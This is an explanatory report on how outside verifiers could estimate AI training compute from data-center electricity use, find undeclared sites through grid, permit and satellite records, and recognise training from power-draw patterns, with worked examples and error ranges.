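# Electricity use as a way to detect AI computing, and what neuromorphic hardware would change

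## What does a data center's electricity use reveal about its computing?

Companies build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers, large buildings that house computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Researchers measure the amount of calculation that goes into a model, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. Every operation uses energy, so governments and researchers have proposed estimating a site's AI computing from outside, based on its electricity draw, grid connection, heat and size. All these estimates depend on a figure for how much computation a chip does per unit of energy. Neuromorphic hardware, chips that copy features of the brain, could change that figure, by ten to a thousand times according to its proponents.

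### Why anyone would measure AI computing from outside

Interest in measuring a data center's computing comes mainly from rules that use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a proxy for how dangerous the model may be. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. That threshold was still in force in July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the Service Desk's *Recital 111*, describes cumulative compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and notes that a model's full range of abilities may become clear only after its release. A developer can, however, estimate compute before training ends. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the same proxy in *Mechanisms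 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think that states might ideally restrict dangerous AI development itself, but that the field understands AI safety too poorly to base a checkable rule on it.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept the threshold. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses it, as does the House's FRONTIER Act, a bill still under revision in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Utah bill with the same threshold died in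 the state Senate in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

A threshold only constrains a company or state that expects others to notice a breach. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, asked AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute and to have outside auditors check the reports. He also noted that doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute would get around almost any such limit. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that tools for checking the work inside a data center are not ready for use, so a treaty to pause training today would probably rely on inspectors and satellites. Electricity use is attractive because a verifier, the outside party that checks whether a data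 center's operator follows the rules, may be able to learn something about it without the operator's help.

### From watts to FLOP

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured in watts (joules per second). A large data center draws tens or hundreds of megawatts (MW, millions of watts), and over weeks its energy use adds up to gigawatt-hours (GWh). One GWh is the energy a 1,000 MW load uses in an hour.

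IT power runs a data center's AI chips, the servers around them, the network and the storage. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), or "overhead" below. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers that covers 96 sites, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, an overhead of about 1.3.

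The other two quantities describe the chips. Each chip has a peak speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which no real workload reaches because processors spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. Energy efficiency at peak is the peak speed divided by the power the equipment draws at that speed. Since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel and the result is in FLOP per joule.

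A developer who wants to know its own training compute does not need electricity data. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, offers a formula based on hardware:

compute = number of chips × time in use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

In one of the Commission's examples, a small language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission also allows developers to estimate the total from the model's design, at roughly six operations per parameter for each unit of training text. But both methods use records that only the developer holds.

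An outsider cannot count the chips and has to get at their number through their power. Dividing facility power by overhead gives IT power. IT power multiplied by peak FLOP per joule gives the top speed of the whole site, and utilisation reduces that to the speed the workload really achieves. Multiplying by the time the work lasts then gives compute:

compute = (facility power ÷ overhead) × peak FLOP per joule × utilisation × time

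A verifier with a meter reading knows the energy consumed without needing to know how long the run lasted. A verifier who knows only how much power the site can draw needs other information to estimate the run's duration and allow for idle hours. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, so assuming a full load all year would overstate the energy by a quarter to two thirds.

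### An example with 100,000 chips

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills gaps in its data, multiplies chip wattage by 1.82 to include the rest of the servers, the network switches and the storage. That makes nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or about 130 MW for 100,000 chips. Specialized AI data centers drew an average of 1.14 times the power of their computing equipment in 2023, so a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 148 MW in total.

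At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the site has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing by the 130 MW of IT power gives an efficiency of about 7.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. At 40% utilisation the actual speed is 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The computers use about 90 GWh during the run, and the meter at the site boundary records about 103 GWh.

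The same site would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just under three days, using 9 GWh of IT energy. It could train the Commission's small language model in less than five hours, which would hardly stand out in a monthly electricity total. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 at around 5 × 10^26 operations on a cluster equal to about 100,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, such a run would take about 145 days and 450 GWh of IT energy. A site of this size was at the frontier then but is ordinary now that the largest in the database exceed 1,000 MW.

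### How wrong the answer can be

If the verifier has only the meter reading of 103 GWh over the run, the estimate of 10^26 FLOP depends on three assumptions. The table varies them one at a time and keeps the reading fixed.

| Term | Example | Alternative | Compute for the same 103 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 1.14 | 1.4 | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 0.75 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 50% | 1.25 × 10^26 |
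| Chip type | H100, 16-bit numbers | A100, the H100's predecessor | 0.5 × 10^26 |
| Chip type | H100, 16-bit numbers | H100, 8-bit numbers | 2 × 10^26 |
| Chip type | H100, 16-bit numbers | Newer chips, 8-bit numbers | 3 × 10^26 |

Overhead adds the least uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another figure. Choosing one value over the other changes the result by about 17%. A verifier can narrow the range further with satellite images, since much of the overhead is cooling and modern AI data centers usually keep their cooling equipment outdoors.

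Utilisation is harder to estimate because it can't be seen from outside the building. A chip running at 30% of its peak can draw nearly as much power as one at 50%, since moving data between memory and processor also takes energy. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so the 40% assumption can understate the compute by a factor of 2.5 at most. The Commission assumes 50% where it lacks a better number, and it accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, even from developers with complete records.

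The estimate depends most on the type of chip. The A100 reaches about 300 trillion FLOP/s on 400 watts, so a site full of A100s would get roughly half as much computing from the same electricity as a site full of H100s, if its servers have the same overhead. Newer chips do more computing per watt than the H100. The documentation of Epoch AI's database gives sample values for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas: 824 MW of IT power and a computing capacity equal to 1,018,696 H100s. The site therefore uses 0.8 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, while an actual H100 uses nearly 1.3. A verifier who saw 824 MW and assumed H100s would expect about 650,000 of them and underestimate the site's computing by more than a third. A site is also more likely to have chips newer than the H100. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and a later chip, the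 B300, brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

An H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The Commission's figure of 989 trillion FLOP/s is the chip's 16-bit speed. Epoch AI uses its 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion, because its analysts believe that most frontier training now runs in that format. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally whatever its precision, so a company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can do twice the legally countable compute on the same energy. The table's last row combines this doubling with the gain from newer chips.

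If every error ran in the same direction, the reading of 103 GWh could mean anything from about 0.3 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That rarely happens, but the 10^26 threshold is in the middle of that range, so the reading alone could not show whether the operator had crossed it.

Chip type is also what the verifier can least observe, because the chips are inside closed buildings. Even for well-documented American sites, Epoch AI usually lacks details about them. Its analysts infer the chip type from records of company purchases and assume that chips go into service about three months after purchase. This works for Microsoft or Google, whose purchases analysts follow closely, but it works badly for an undeclared data center, one that the operator keeps from the verifier, because an operator who hides a building has reason to hide the purchase records too. Chip efficiency also keeps rising, whereas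 utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI uses a trend of 1.26 times more FLOP/s per watt each year, which compounds to about 2.5 times in four years. A verifier who used the same figure to convert power to computing for that long would miss more than half of the computing at a site with up-to-date chips.

A data center's electricity use also doesn't correspond exactly to the computing that developers must count under EU law. The European Commission's guidelines let developers leave out model evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the production of synthetic training data that they make public. An electricity meter records the power used for all of this work, but not for any training done at another site.

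### Existence, size and activity

People have proposed electricity monitoring for several purposes, and the data serve some better than others. A verifier may want to detect an undeclared data center, estimate the size of a known one, or learn what its operator is doing with it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between unauthorised data centers and unauthorised training runs, since a state could break an agreement with a hidden data center or with a forbidden run in a declared one. Scher and Thiergart likewise treat finding the compute and checking how its owner uses it as separate tasks with different tools.

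Showing that a data center exists requires the least detail from electricity data. The verifier looks in grid records, permits or satellite images for a large load that no known factory or town explains. The load has to be big enough to notice, but the verifier hardly needs the conversion formula. Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret sites is the best use of effort and would rather track chips from the factories that make them. One of their reasons is distributed training, in which several sites work together on one model. Their example of a cluster that could take part has 5,000 chips. With H100s, such a cluster would draw about 7 MW, a twentieth as much as the example site, and twenty of them could match that site if the connections between them didn't slow the work.

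The formula most directly estimates the size of a data center's computing, though it requires knowing the chip type. Wasil and colleagues expect that a reasonably accurate energy measurement would give an approximate FLOP count, but they say that converting energy to FLOP needs more research and that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. Some rules set limits far below what such readings could detect. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operand. The limit equals about 760 H100s,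 or a little over 1 MW of facility power. The rule also adds up capacity across linked sites and counts it by customer, and an electricity total cannot show which customer the chips are working for.

Total electricity use reveals least about what kind of work a data center is doing. Over a year, the example site might use about the same amount of electricity whether it completed a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP or spent every hour on inference, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI says outsiders often do not know for sure who uses the compute at sites it has studied closely. Changes in power draw over time reveal more than the total, since training and inference load the chips differently. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify work from power readings when the operator is a state that wants to deceive, though perhaps feasible with temporary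 access to the operator's code.

Energy totals can still show that an operator has not completed a forbidden run, even when they cannot prove that it has. The verifier takes the most efficient chips in use, assumes perfect utilisation, and works out the least energy a forbidden run could need. At the efficiency of the Abilene example, counted in 8-bit operations, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 11 GWh of IT energy. A site whose computers have used less than that since it opened cannot have completed such a run by itself, whatever its operator claims. Scher and Thiergart describe similar accounting at declared sites, where the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and the verifier checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The energy argument holds only if the verifier knows how efficient the best chips are.

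### What neuromorphic hardware changes

Neuromorphic chips place memory beside the processing and do work only when a signal arrives. Both features are modeled on the brain and can cut the energy a task needs. In the conversion formula, this changes the peak FLOP per joule but not the overhead. If new hardware needs g times less energy than the comparison hardware for the same work, a given amount of electricity supports g times as much computing, and the minimum energy for a forbidden run falls by the same factor. Here g compares the energy of whole tasks because FLOP may be a poor unit for these chips, many of which run networks whose parts send brief pulses instead of multiplying numbers at every step. Article 51 of the EU AI Act partly addresses the problem by requiring the Commission to amend the compute thresholds when necessary, and it names "increased hardware efficiency" as one possible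 reason. Even with amended thresholds, a verifier outside the site would still have to find out which chips it contains.

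## How would undeclared data centers be found from grid, permit and satellite records?

A verifier has to know that a data center exists before it can estimate how much computing the data center does. Companies usually make this easy because they announce their projects, ask a utility for power, apply for permits and build large halls visible from above. An undeclared data center would not be announced, but it would still need land, electricity and cooling. Several groups have proposed searching for signs of these, and they disagree about how much a search would find.

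### How much researchers expect from a search

Wasil and colleagues classify energy monitoring and remote sensing (observation by satellite or aircraft) as "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a state can use to monitor another without its consent. A verifier could obtain another country's grid data through espionage, or use its own devices to measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, they cite economic research that compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. They think such methods could plausibly detect large AI infrastructure, but perhaps not smaller violations.

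Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a narrower use of power-system information. If an agreement required states to declare their data centers, a verifier could check each list for omissions against what it knows about that state's power system. They think even coarse information would help, although it reveals very little about the computing inside. States may not want to share such information, since the layout of a power grid is strategically valuable. A secure computer could compare the state's declaration with the verifier's own estimate and release only the result. Secrets could still leak, because the verifier might phrase its queries to locate the largest loads, and the state might learn how much the verifier already knew.

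Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful and would rather track chips. They still include power grid analysis among the tools of intelligence agencies, and say that a search might work if an agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. The 5,000-chip cluster in their example would draw only about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal it. They rate satellite photography as highly feasible within a year, but warn that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others.

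*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six main "layers" of verification, including whistleblower programs, security features in chips, and intelligence work. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own. A state could use its intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centers without help from others, but it is unclear how well this would work, and the results would be hard for third parties to check. The paper treats satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements to the six layers.

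Much of the disagreement is about how small a site can be and still matter. None of these researchers doubts that a state can find some very large data centers from outside. But Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, a search that finds only sites of 100 MW or more would miss the ones a violator would choose. All four works survey possible methods, and none tried a search on real sites.

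### What each kind of record shows

A utility meters how much power each large customer draws for billing. A verifier in another country may have only totals for a region or a substation, and must subtract the demand it can explain from the total. The remainder suggests an undeclared site only if it is larger than the error in the estimate of explained demand. If a region draws 10,000 MW on average and the verifier can account for that demand to within 2%, the error could be as large as 200 MW, enough to hide the example site with 100,000 H100s, which draws 148 MW. At a substation that supplies 300 MW, the same 2% error would be only 6 MW, and the site would be obvious. Grid data also leave out any electricity that a site generates for itself.

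Connection requests can give earlier warning, because a developer has to request a large power supply well before needing it, sometimes before construction starts. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, reported new load announcements in 2024, many of them for large data centers, according to Epoch AI. However, a request shows only what a developer hopes to build, and the developer may later change those plans.

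Most data centers keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails, and because these pollute the air, American sites normally need an air quality permit for them. The permit shows how many generators the operator plans and how powerful each one is. If the backup covers the full load, a permit for 50 generators of 3 MW each would suggest a site of about 150 MW. Operators often size their backup this way, but at the largest AI data centers backup capacity is increasingly much lower than peak load, so the method can underestimate them. Gas turbines need air permits too, and applications may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Local governments differ in what they publish, and rules vary even more between countries.

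Satellite images show what developers have built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes what a trained analyst looks for in daylight photographs. The main halls are large, often with flat, pale roofs, and can resemble warehouses, but warehouses have trucks and loading bays around their edges. Substations, which lower the voltage of the incoming supply, usually look like open gray lots with transformers and steel frames, though in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates they may be indoors. Analysts can identify the main features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, but need about 30 centimeters or better to count the small fans on some cooling units. Recent images this sharp cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have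 10-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings.

Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so a working data center cannot avoid producing it. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed sites, but the evidence is still thin. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to learn when a known site begins operating and what cooling equipment it has. The sharpest commercial thermal satellite may be HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on 30 March 2026 and which has pixels as small as 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to detect warm roofs, chillers and substations, but lists this as a subject for future research. Thermal images could show whether a finished building is running, which daylight photographs rarely do. Estimating how many megawatts it uses would be harder,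 because surface temperature also depends on the weather and the type of cooling.

### From a news report to a count of chips

Epoch AI has published a method for estimating computing from these records. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its model to companies instead of publishing it.

Epoch AI's analysts start with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, they first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Knowing that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that could be data centers. They confirmed the match by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others, as when the analysts found Amazon and Microsoft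 sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio.

The analysts tell a data center from a factory or warehouse by looking for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators along its sides and a substation nearby. They then use older images to date when the land was cleared, when each hall was roofed and when construction ended.

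The next step is to identify the cooling equipment and count it. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans on top. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, each has 24. Cooling towers have fewer and much larger fans. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. A formula converts the result to IT power:

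IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. The result is the power a site can support, not what it uses on a given day.

The analysts then use the IT power to estimate the number of chips and their computing capacity, as described earlier. They usually infer the type of chip from purchase records. For example, they assume that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100.

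### How accurate the estimates are

Cooling equipment is an imperfect guide to power because the same unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Based on product specifications, Epoch AI says the actual cooling capacity could be between half and twice what its model predicts. The table compares three estimates with other evidence. The figures for Memphis come from the Federation of American Scientists.

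| Site | Estimate from cooling equipment | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha, Nebraska (one building) | 210.5 MW of cooling | About 212 MW, from the water flow in a permit |
| xAI Colossus, Memphis, Tennessee | 200–500 MW | 300 MW, the published capacity |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 1,500 MW at first | Unrealistic for a building of that size |

In Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their estimate almost exactly matched the permit. In Wisconsin, they applied the formula for cooling towers to equipment that turned out to be air-cooled condensers. They noticed the error because the result was absurd, but a smaller error of the same kind might go unnoticed at an undocumented site.

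At sites where Epoch AI had a reference value, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, its model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. That is better than the specifications would suggest, but the largest error was bigger before the analysts tuned the model, partly to these same reference data. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a test on new sites would be. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If it estimated 130 MW for a site, the true figure would probably be between 93 and 182 MW, enough for 71,000 to 140,000 H100s. Uncertainty about the type of chip makes the number of chips even less certain.

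Several independent records can narrow the estimate of a data center's power. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on the total power of each building, some of them direct reports and others based on its cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The method doesn't work on some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, though one building can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat in the same space.

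### How much of the world's AI computing is in the database

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. It calculates this share by dividing the capacity of the sites it has found by a world total based on its own estimates of chip sales.

This figure does not measure the chance of finding any given site, because the analysts mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024, concentrate on the largest ones and know the United States best. Some of the missing 55% therefore belongs to companies that are hiding nothing, and more staff could probably find a good part of it. A government with its own satellites and intelligence services would also have more information than a research institute that relies mainly on public sources. But nearly all of Epoch AI's leads come from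 mentions of a project in the news, in databases or on social media, which an operator who wants to keep a site secret would try to prevent. Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites and says that data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of AI computing.

Between 22% and 70% of AI computing could be outside the database, and a treaty verifier relying on it could not tell how much of that computing was undeclared and how much was declared but unlisted.

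### What images showed in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with official statements at two sites. At the first, the company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center with 20 halls in the emirate of Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement showed the site's outline and disturbed soil, confirming that work had begun.

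Later statements matched the images less well. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steel frame still seemed to be only nearing completion. The report notes that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The company had also said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in its April statement it said an "initial project phase" would end in December 2026, and the images supported this later date.

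Ajman also shows how little an early image reveals to an analyst who doesn't know what to look for. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the area contained two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, with nothing to suggest a data center. The report concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since the buildings may be too generic to recognize. According to the report, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a verifier would have many chances to photograph a large one before it opened.

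The second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was already running with a stated 200,000 chips. The analyst used the images to help estimate its power supply. Memphis's utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for a planned substation, and the analyst inferred about the same for another of similar size. This was consistent with the additional 150 MW that the utility said xAI had requested. The utility had said so by May 2025, before the report came out, so the case is an illustration of the method rather than a test of it.

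According to the report, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. A verifier relying on the permit would have counted fewer than half of the 35 turbines, and one relying on the utility's records would have missed whatever power they supplied.

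These results are encouraging for checking a company's claims about a known site. They are not fully independent of Epoch AI's work, because the report's author had contributed to its database and its analysis of satellite images. Both cases began with a known location, so neither shows how often an analyst would find a site without one.

### What governments already collect

Governments could improve on this with data that outside researchers don't have. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, as revised in 2023, requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use. At 1.3 kW per chip, 500 kW is enough for about 380 H100s, so the threshold is far below the size of any site discussed here. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense and civil protection, and a state that wanted to hide AI work would not report it. The reports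 could still help find an undeclared site, since a verifier can subtract the known data centers' electricity use from a region's demand and examine what is left.

American federal statistics are coarser. The Energy Information Administration surveys utilities each year about their electricity sales, but by broad customer groups such as homes, businesses and industry, so the results don't show the use of individual data centers.

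Requests to connect to the grid give more detail about individual projects, but grid operators and utilities hold them. Totals can count the same project more than once, because a developer may ask several utilities for power and build only where it gets an answer first. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires customers asking for 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. That threshold would capture the example site with 100,000 H100s, but not the 5,000-chip clusters that worry Scher and Thiergart, which would draw about a tenth of the threshold.

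### Picking out one site among many

Even complete records would leave a verifier with a long list of ordinary sites to rule out. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 count of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, out of tens of thousands in total. The number above 10 MW must have grown since, with the AI construction boom. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database average about 200 MW of facility power. Factories and other heavy users of electricity add many more loads of the same size. Not all data centers run AI, either. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to other kinds of computing.

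A 10 MW site could power about 6,800 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, these would take around 14 months to train a model with 10^26 FLOP and about six weeks to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25. A verifier that ignored everything below 10 MW would be assuming that nobody would wait that long or train across several such sites.

False alarms are a serious problem when the targets are rare. Suppose a country has 5,000 electricity customers that draw 10 MW or more, and five of them are undeclared AI data centers. An analyst who flags 90% of the hidden sites and 2% of the ordinary ones would get four or five real finds and about 100 false alarms. A government might be able to inspect every flagged site in its own country, but it would be hard to demand the same access from a rival.

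A second kind of record helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first. If the analyst then checked the flagged sites against permits, with the same error rates, only two false alarms would remain, along with about four of the five real sites. This is why Epoch AI looks for cooling units, generators and a substation together, and why Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods. But the errors may not be independent. A factory with a large power supply may also have a substation, backup generators and cooling towers, so it could pass several tests for the same reason.

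The example also assumes that hidden sites look like declared ones. Operators who expect a search can hide or disguise their sites, and there is no published figure for how well the methods would find such sites. Epoch AI's error margins come from commercial sites, whose owners had little reason to disguise them from satellites.

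## Can a power meter show that a data center is training a model?

A verifier who has found a data center still has to learn what its chips are doing. Total electricity use reveals little about that, but power draw also changes from second to second, and training on many linked chips makes it rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In 2026, several researchers tested whether instruments could recognize training by measuring changes like these. The results were better than earlier writers had expected, but none of the tests measured the power of a whole data center.

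### Why training has a rhythm

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, in a long series of steps. In each step, every chip runs the model on its own share of the training text and calculates how the model's parameters should change to improve its output. The chips then exchange these results, combine them and update the parameters. No chip can start the next step until all the others have finished.

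Calculating takes much more power than communicating, so each training step has a high-power phase and a low-power phase. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that the chips' power draw rises and falls together because they all have to wait for the slowest chip. This matters more as the number of chips grows. If N chips change their draw by the same amount at the same moment, the total changes by N times that amount, whereas independent changes would typically make the total fluctuate by only about √N times that amount. With 10,000 chips, the synchronized swing is about 100 times as large.

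Estimates of the swing's size differ. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing such loads, an H100's draw falls by 80% within milliseconds when it pauses its calculations to communicate, and a training job on 50,000 chips might go from 35 MW to 7 MW. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assumed a drop of about 30%, based on published measurements. At 700 watts each, the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example draw 70 MW, so their swing would be 21 MW with a 30% drop and 56 MW with an 80% drop. Both are consistent with *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), which describes swings of tens of megawatts that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds. Ko and Zhu modeled a cycle of about one second.

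Inference has no such shared rhythm. A chip answering users' requests also works in steps, writing each answer one piece at a time, but its workload keeps changing because the software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. Reading a prompt also takes more power than writing an answer, and prompts arrive at irregular times. Servers handle different requests and are not synchronized, so their fluctuations largely cancel across a whole site. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), which argues for designing data centers and power grids together, describes the result as a smooth load that follows users' activity over the day.

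### What earlier writers expected

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had doubts about classifying work from power readings, mainly because of how little speed an operator might lose by disguising it. They suggested that an operator might make training pass for inference by giving up about 20% of its speed, and that a state could tolerate that slowdown.

Scher and Thiergart had more hope for a method that compares a data center's power draw with a recording of approved work, and thought it could be ready within two years. Inspectors would read the operator's code to confirm that the chips were running permitted inference, and would record the power draw at the same time. Afterwards they would need only the meter, and would ask to see the code again if the readings no longer matched the recording. The operator would still have to show its code to outsiders, and the inspectors might find it hard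 to be sure that this was the code actually running.

### Tests on individual chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They ran each model in inference and in three forms of training. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labeled examples, first separated AI work from other computing and then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that weren't in its examples. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

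Training stood out mainly in the brief moment when the chip updates the model's parameters, which is quieter than the rest of the step and has its own mix of frequencies. The classifier did not rely on the swing between calculation and communication, because a single chip has no others to wait for and the probe doesn't register changes in current slower than 34 cycles a second. The verifier could use a slower instrument, since the classifier was still right about 95% of the time at 38,000 readings a second. A more serious gap is that the inference recordings covered only reading prompts, not writing answers, so the 97% figure leaves out much of what a chatbot's chips do.

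Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a classifier that had no examples of it. The classifier still detected at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so it may not help against a new one. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, which is more than Scher and Thiergart's 20%, but a patient state might still accept the delay. At the example site, the same loss of speed would lengthen a 29-day run to between 40 and 95 days.

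In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, collected once a second. They recorded about 117 chip-hours of work on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, and their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On undisguised work, it was at least 99% accurate even for a type of chip it had no examples of. Tests on a single H200 cannot show whether a classifier works on other chips. Detection fell to 43–87% against the hardest disguises, which they designed knowing how the classifier worked, though they argue that disguising training would slow it too much to be economic for the largest models.

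Power was one of the nine readings, so this result doesn't show how well a power meter would do alone. The readings also pass through software that the operator may control. Rahman and Tajdari say the method works only if the chips have built-in protection against false readings. A meter owned by the verifier would not need that protection.

False alarms would be a problem on a large site. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute periods without training. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips running inference would have around 3,000 wrongly flagged chips at any moment, so a verifier would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of reacting to each flag.

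In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Scher and Thiergart's idea of recording the approved work first, using 23.4 hours of recordings of the current drawn by one H200 with a small language model. The detector learned only what the declared work looked like (reading prompts, writing answers and idling) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of training. None of the five disguises lowered that figure, though Kimpson did not adapt them to the detector. On the test day, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically after three seconds.

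The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except about half an hour of that time. Kimpson calculates that with so little inference data, the true rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as six an hour. That would be too many for inspectors to follow up.

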